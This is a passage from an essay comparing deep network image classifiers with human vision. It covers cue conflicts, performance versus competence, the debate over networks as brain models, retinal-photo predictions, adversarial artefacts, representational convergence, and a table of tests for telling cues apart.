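Step 3 follows only in a weak form. The classifier answers "cow" when w₁g + w₂s > 0, where g stands for grass and s for shape. If a person gives grass a weight of 0.49 and shape 0.51, and a network does the reverse, then for a cow on the beach (g = −1, s = 1) the person's sum is 0.02 and the network's is −0.02. They disagree although their rules are almost identical. If the shape signal were 5 per cent stronger, the network would answer "cow" too, whereas a network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would need a shape signal more than nine times as strong. Different answers therefore prove that two rules differ, but only changing the cues by degrees, or removing each in turn, can show by how much.

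Step 4 depends on what a concept is. If a category's content is just the properties an observer uses to decide membership, step 4 restates step 3. People usually mean more than that by a concept. One birdwatcher may recognise robins by their song and another by their red breast, yet both have the concept of a robin, because either would accept correction from a closer look or a good field guide. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs has no second source to correct it, so its category has no content beyond its sorting rule.

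The inference is less secure for vision-language models, which can also answer questions about cows without an image of one. The models that Dan tested often misjudged spatial relations in pictures, although they could judge the same relations from the objects' positions.

### Different performance, same competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against reading too much into changed answers. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. A failure can also persist in a fairer test. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers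 therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who still did not acquire its grammar.

People and networks work under different constraints too. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a network may receive the whole picture in equal detail. People can describe a strange pattern however they like, while a classifier has to choose from its list of labels. Firestone reports two cases in which a fairer test reduced an apparent difference.

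Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and then computed adversarial examples for them. They altered a picture of a cat until the networks called it a dog, and it looked enough like a dog that people who saw it briefly called it one too. In another experiment, people could recognise an airplane from a small patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy dropped abruptly when the patch was made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped just as abruptly.

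Firestone's objection is a good one against claims about what networks *cannot* do. In several experiments that support it, researchers retrained only a network's last layer and found shape information that its usual answers had not revealed. The objection is much weaker against claims about content, which concern the properties that determine the network's answer. A network that registers the cat's outline but still answers "Indian elephant" is sorting by something other than that outline.

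Firestone also gives an example of a difference that remains under fairer testing. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs on simple abstract drawings. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best CNN was not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and seeing the drawings did not require unusually sharp vision. The result applies to CNNs of that period, not to every later design.

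### Data, labels and human habits

The differences may come from the photographs and labels rather than from the learner. Training on repainted photographs gave ResNet-50 a shape bias without any change to its design, and Firestone concludes that CNNs had never needed to use shape.

That explains where the difference came from but doesn't remove it. The Tsimane' children who extended a name by material probably got the habit from their surroundings, but it was still their habit. Likewise, a network that learned to use grass as a cue still uses it, regardless of who chose the photographs. The objection does limit what a study of one trained network can show. Its conclusions apply to that network and perhaps others with similar training, but not to neural networks in general. Bowers and colleagues doubt that training history fully explains the difference, because networks trained to have a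 shape bias still preferred other cues when they learned unfamiliar figures.

People also use texture and context, so a comparison can go wrong by idealising people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Firestone makes a related point about first answers, using the example of two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*. One might say "man" and the other "marble", and each might have given the other's answer second. A person who calls a picture a teapot may also have noticed that it has the surface of a golf ball.

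Most of the experiments avoid the most serious form of this objection by testing actual people under time pressure. But it still applies to many cues, such as outlines, surfaces and surroundings, which people and networks both use in different proportions. It applies less to compression traces, which people normally can't see, and to the line figures, where networks ignored relations that people relied on.

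### A good prediction from the wrong cue

The longest dispute on this subject began when Bowers and colleagues attacked the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. Defenders of that claim point to the networks' accuracy and to how well they predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues answer that one system can predict another without sharing its mechanism. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock has no gears but perfectly predicts the time shown by a mechanical clock.

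Their best evidence concerns representational similarity analysis, a common way of comparing a network with a brain. Researchers show both systems the same n pictures and measure how far apart each system's responses to every pair of pictures are. They then correlate the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the category. In one condition, they placed the patches far apart in the picture for categories whose responses were far apart in a macaque's visual cortex. This network was then as similar to the macaque data as a network trained on natural photographs without patches, even though the macaque had never learned to sort objects by such patches.

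The data behind such comparisons were also thin. At the time, Brain-Score's ranking for the highest visual area was based on data from three monkeys in all and two very similar sets of pictures. One network ranked in the top ten on one test for the primary visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another for the same area.

In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept that some praise of networks has been exaggerated, but they regard every reported difference from people as describing only the networks of its time. Networks once had a texture bias, and by 2023 some had a shape bias close to people's. They also ask why critics single out networks when many psychological findings have no rival model that can take a picture as input.

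Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that a model's failure refutes that model, not the whole class. Neural networks can in principle implement any computation, so researchers can use them as a language for stating hypotheses. Because these models can take any image as input, researchers can also run demanding tests on them, such as metamers and controversial stimuli. Schrimpf and co-authors complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative and avoid the public benchmarks.

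In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They also name alternatives, including JIM, a 1992 network that recognises simple line drawings and accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. JIM can't process photographs, and its defenders and critics disagree about whether that limitation is acceptable. Bowers and colleagues add that few commentators addressed the problem of correlated cues.

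They also blame peer review for rewarding similarities between networks and people. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes this complaint at length. Golan and colleagues think the published list of failures suggests that the field is quite open to unfavorable results.

Later results have mostly supported Wichmann and colleagues on particular failures. Some newer models do well on the animal anagrams, and a few make human-like mistakes on silhouettes. But better models don't remove the problem of correlated cues, because it lies in the method of comparison. If shape and texture go together in the test pictures, a model that predicts people's answers perfectly could be using either cue.

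### When a cue that people don't use is right

These results don't show that the human cue is the correct one. The X-ray networks could raise their scores by recognising the hospital, which is plainly a mistake in a diagnostic tool. But networks can also find real information that people miss. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Corrado and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested on two further sets, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks estimated a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average and told men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Doctors had not thought that such photographs contained this information, or at least not in a measurable form.

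Whether relying on a cue is an error depends on how the cue is connected to what it predicts. The hospital mark changes when a patient moves to another hospital, even though the patient's lungs stay the same. A sign of sex in the eye, if that is what the network found, stays with the patient. Doctors use neither cue, so the hospital mark can't be an error just because it is unfamiliar to people.

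The evidence that the network found such a sign is good but incomplete. Poplin and colleagues report that the networks used anatomical features, such as the optic disc and the blood vessels, but this does not show whether the cue is a vessel's width, colour or course. Testing on new patients rules out memorisation, but ruling out a cue tied to the camera or clinic requires some patients from elsewhere. The X-ray networks also did well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied their training images.

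Critics had described the fragile patterns that adversarial examples exploit as noise, while Ilyas and colleagues argued that they were real features of the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) adds a third possibility, that some are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed, and someone who understands this effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

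Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A signal that jumps between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up n smooth waves,

(4/π) Σ_k sin((2k − 1)x) / (2k − 1), for k from 1 to n.

Next to each jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but is misleading about the signal's height. In a heart recording, it might help separate the phases of a beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious harm. So whether an artefact counts as an error depends partly on what the signal is used for.

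An unfamiliar pattern can also be real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. To tell such patterns from artefacts, Buckner suggests triangulation, which means analysing the same data with several methods and trusting the features that keep turning up.

This should reveal artefacts of one network's design, but it would not reveal a shortcut in the pictures, since networks of many designs could all learn the copyright tag on the horse photographs. For the retinal networks, researchers would want to vary the cameras and clinics as well as the methods.

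### Whether capable models end up alike

Differences in content might also be temporary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on one representation of the world. They reason in part that the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations can serve all of them.

They test this by comparing which items two models place close together. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the k nearest neighbours of item x according to models A and B, the models' agreement on x is

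|N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k,

the share of neighbours they have in common. Vision models that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed with one another more than weaker ones did. Better language models, which received only the captions, also agreed more with vision models that received the pictures. The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16, or one to two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

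Some of the vision evidence fits the hypothesis. Two CNNs from different families made much the same mistakes, and networks trained on larger and more varied collections generally came closer to people's judgements of which objects are alike. Other results count against it. ViT-22B was more accurate than people on altered pictures, but its mistakes were hardly more human-like than ResNet-50's. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that the mismatch between networks' strategies and people's was growing as networks became larger and more accurate.

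Agreement among models is also weak evidence of agreement with people, because models that learn from the same web pictures can pick up the same shortcuts. A list of neighbours shows which items a model groups together, but not which cues it uses to group them. The network that sorted by pixel patches got its brain-like distances from a cue that no animal was using. Dujmović and colleagues deliberately placed the patches to produce that result, and such a match is less likely to arise by accident across thousands of varied pictures. Still, the evidence for convergence is stronger for which things models treat as similar than for how models recognise them.

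### Learning from a trained model

A doctor can't learn which cues the retinal networks learned to use from their answers alone, however accurate, and a psychologist can't learn how human vision works just from a network's correct labels for cats. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a generic network with few theoretical constraints does not yet represent its subject in the scientific sense, partly because its users skip the interpretation that would connect the model to the world.

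When several cues appear together in the pictures, giving the same label as people is no evidence that a model has the same concept. Evidence has to come from tests that a model relying on different cues from people would probably fail.

| What someone wants to know | Test |
|---|---|
| Whether a cue affects the answer | Change only that cue, and show the same pictures to people and the model |
| Whether a weaker cue counts at all | Remove the stronger one |
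| Whether the arrangement of parts matters | Keep the parts and change how they relate |
| Whether two models differ in a way nobody has thought of | Compute pictures on which they disagree, and ask people what they see |
| Whether people and the model find the same pictures hard | Compare errors on pictures that people get right about half the time |
| Whether a cue belongs to the object or to the collection | Test pictures from other places and cameras |

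The doctor could start by altering one candidate sign in the retinal photographs, such as the width of the blood vessels, and checking whether the networks' answers change. If they do, and the effect holds at other clinics, the doctor could then teach the sign to people and test them on new photographs. They may fail, as people did when the colour of one segment was the only useful cue. Doctors could then still use the network as an instrument, but they would not have learned its concept.
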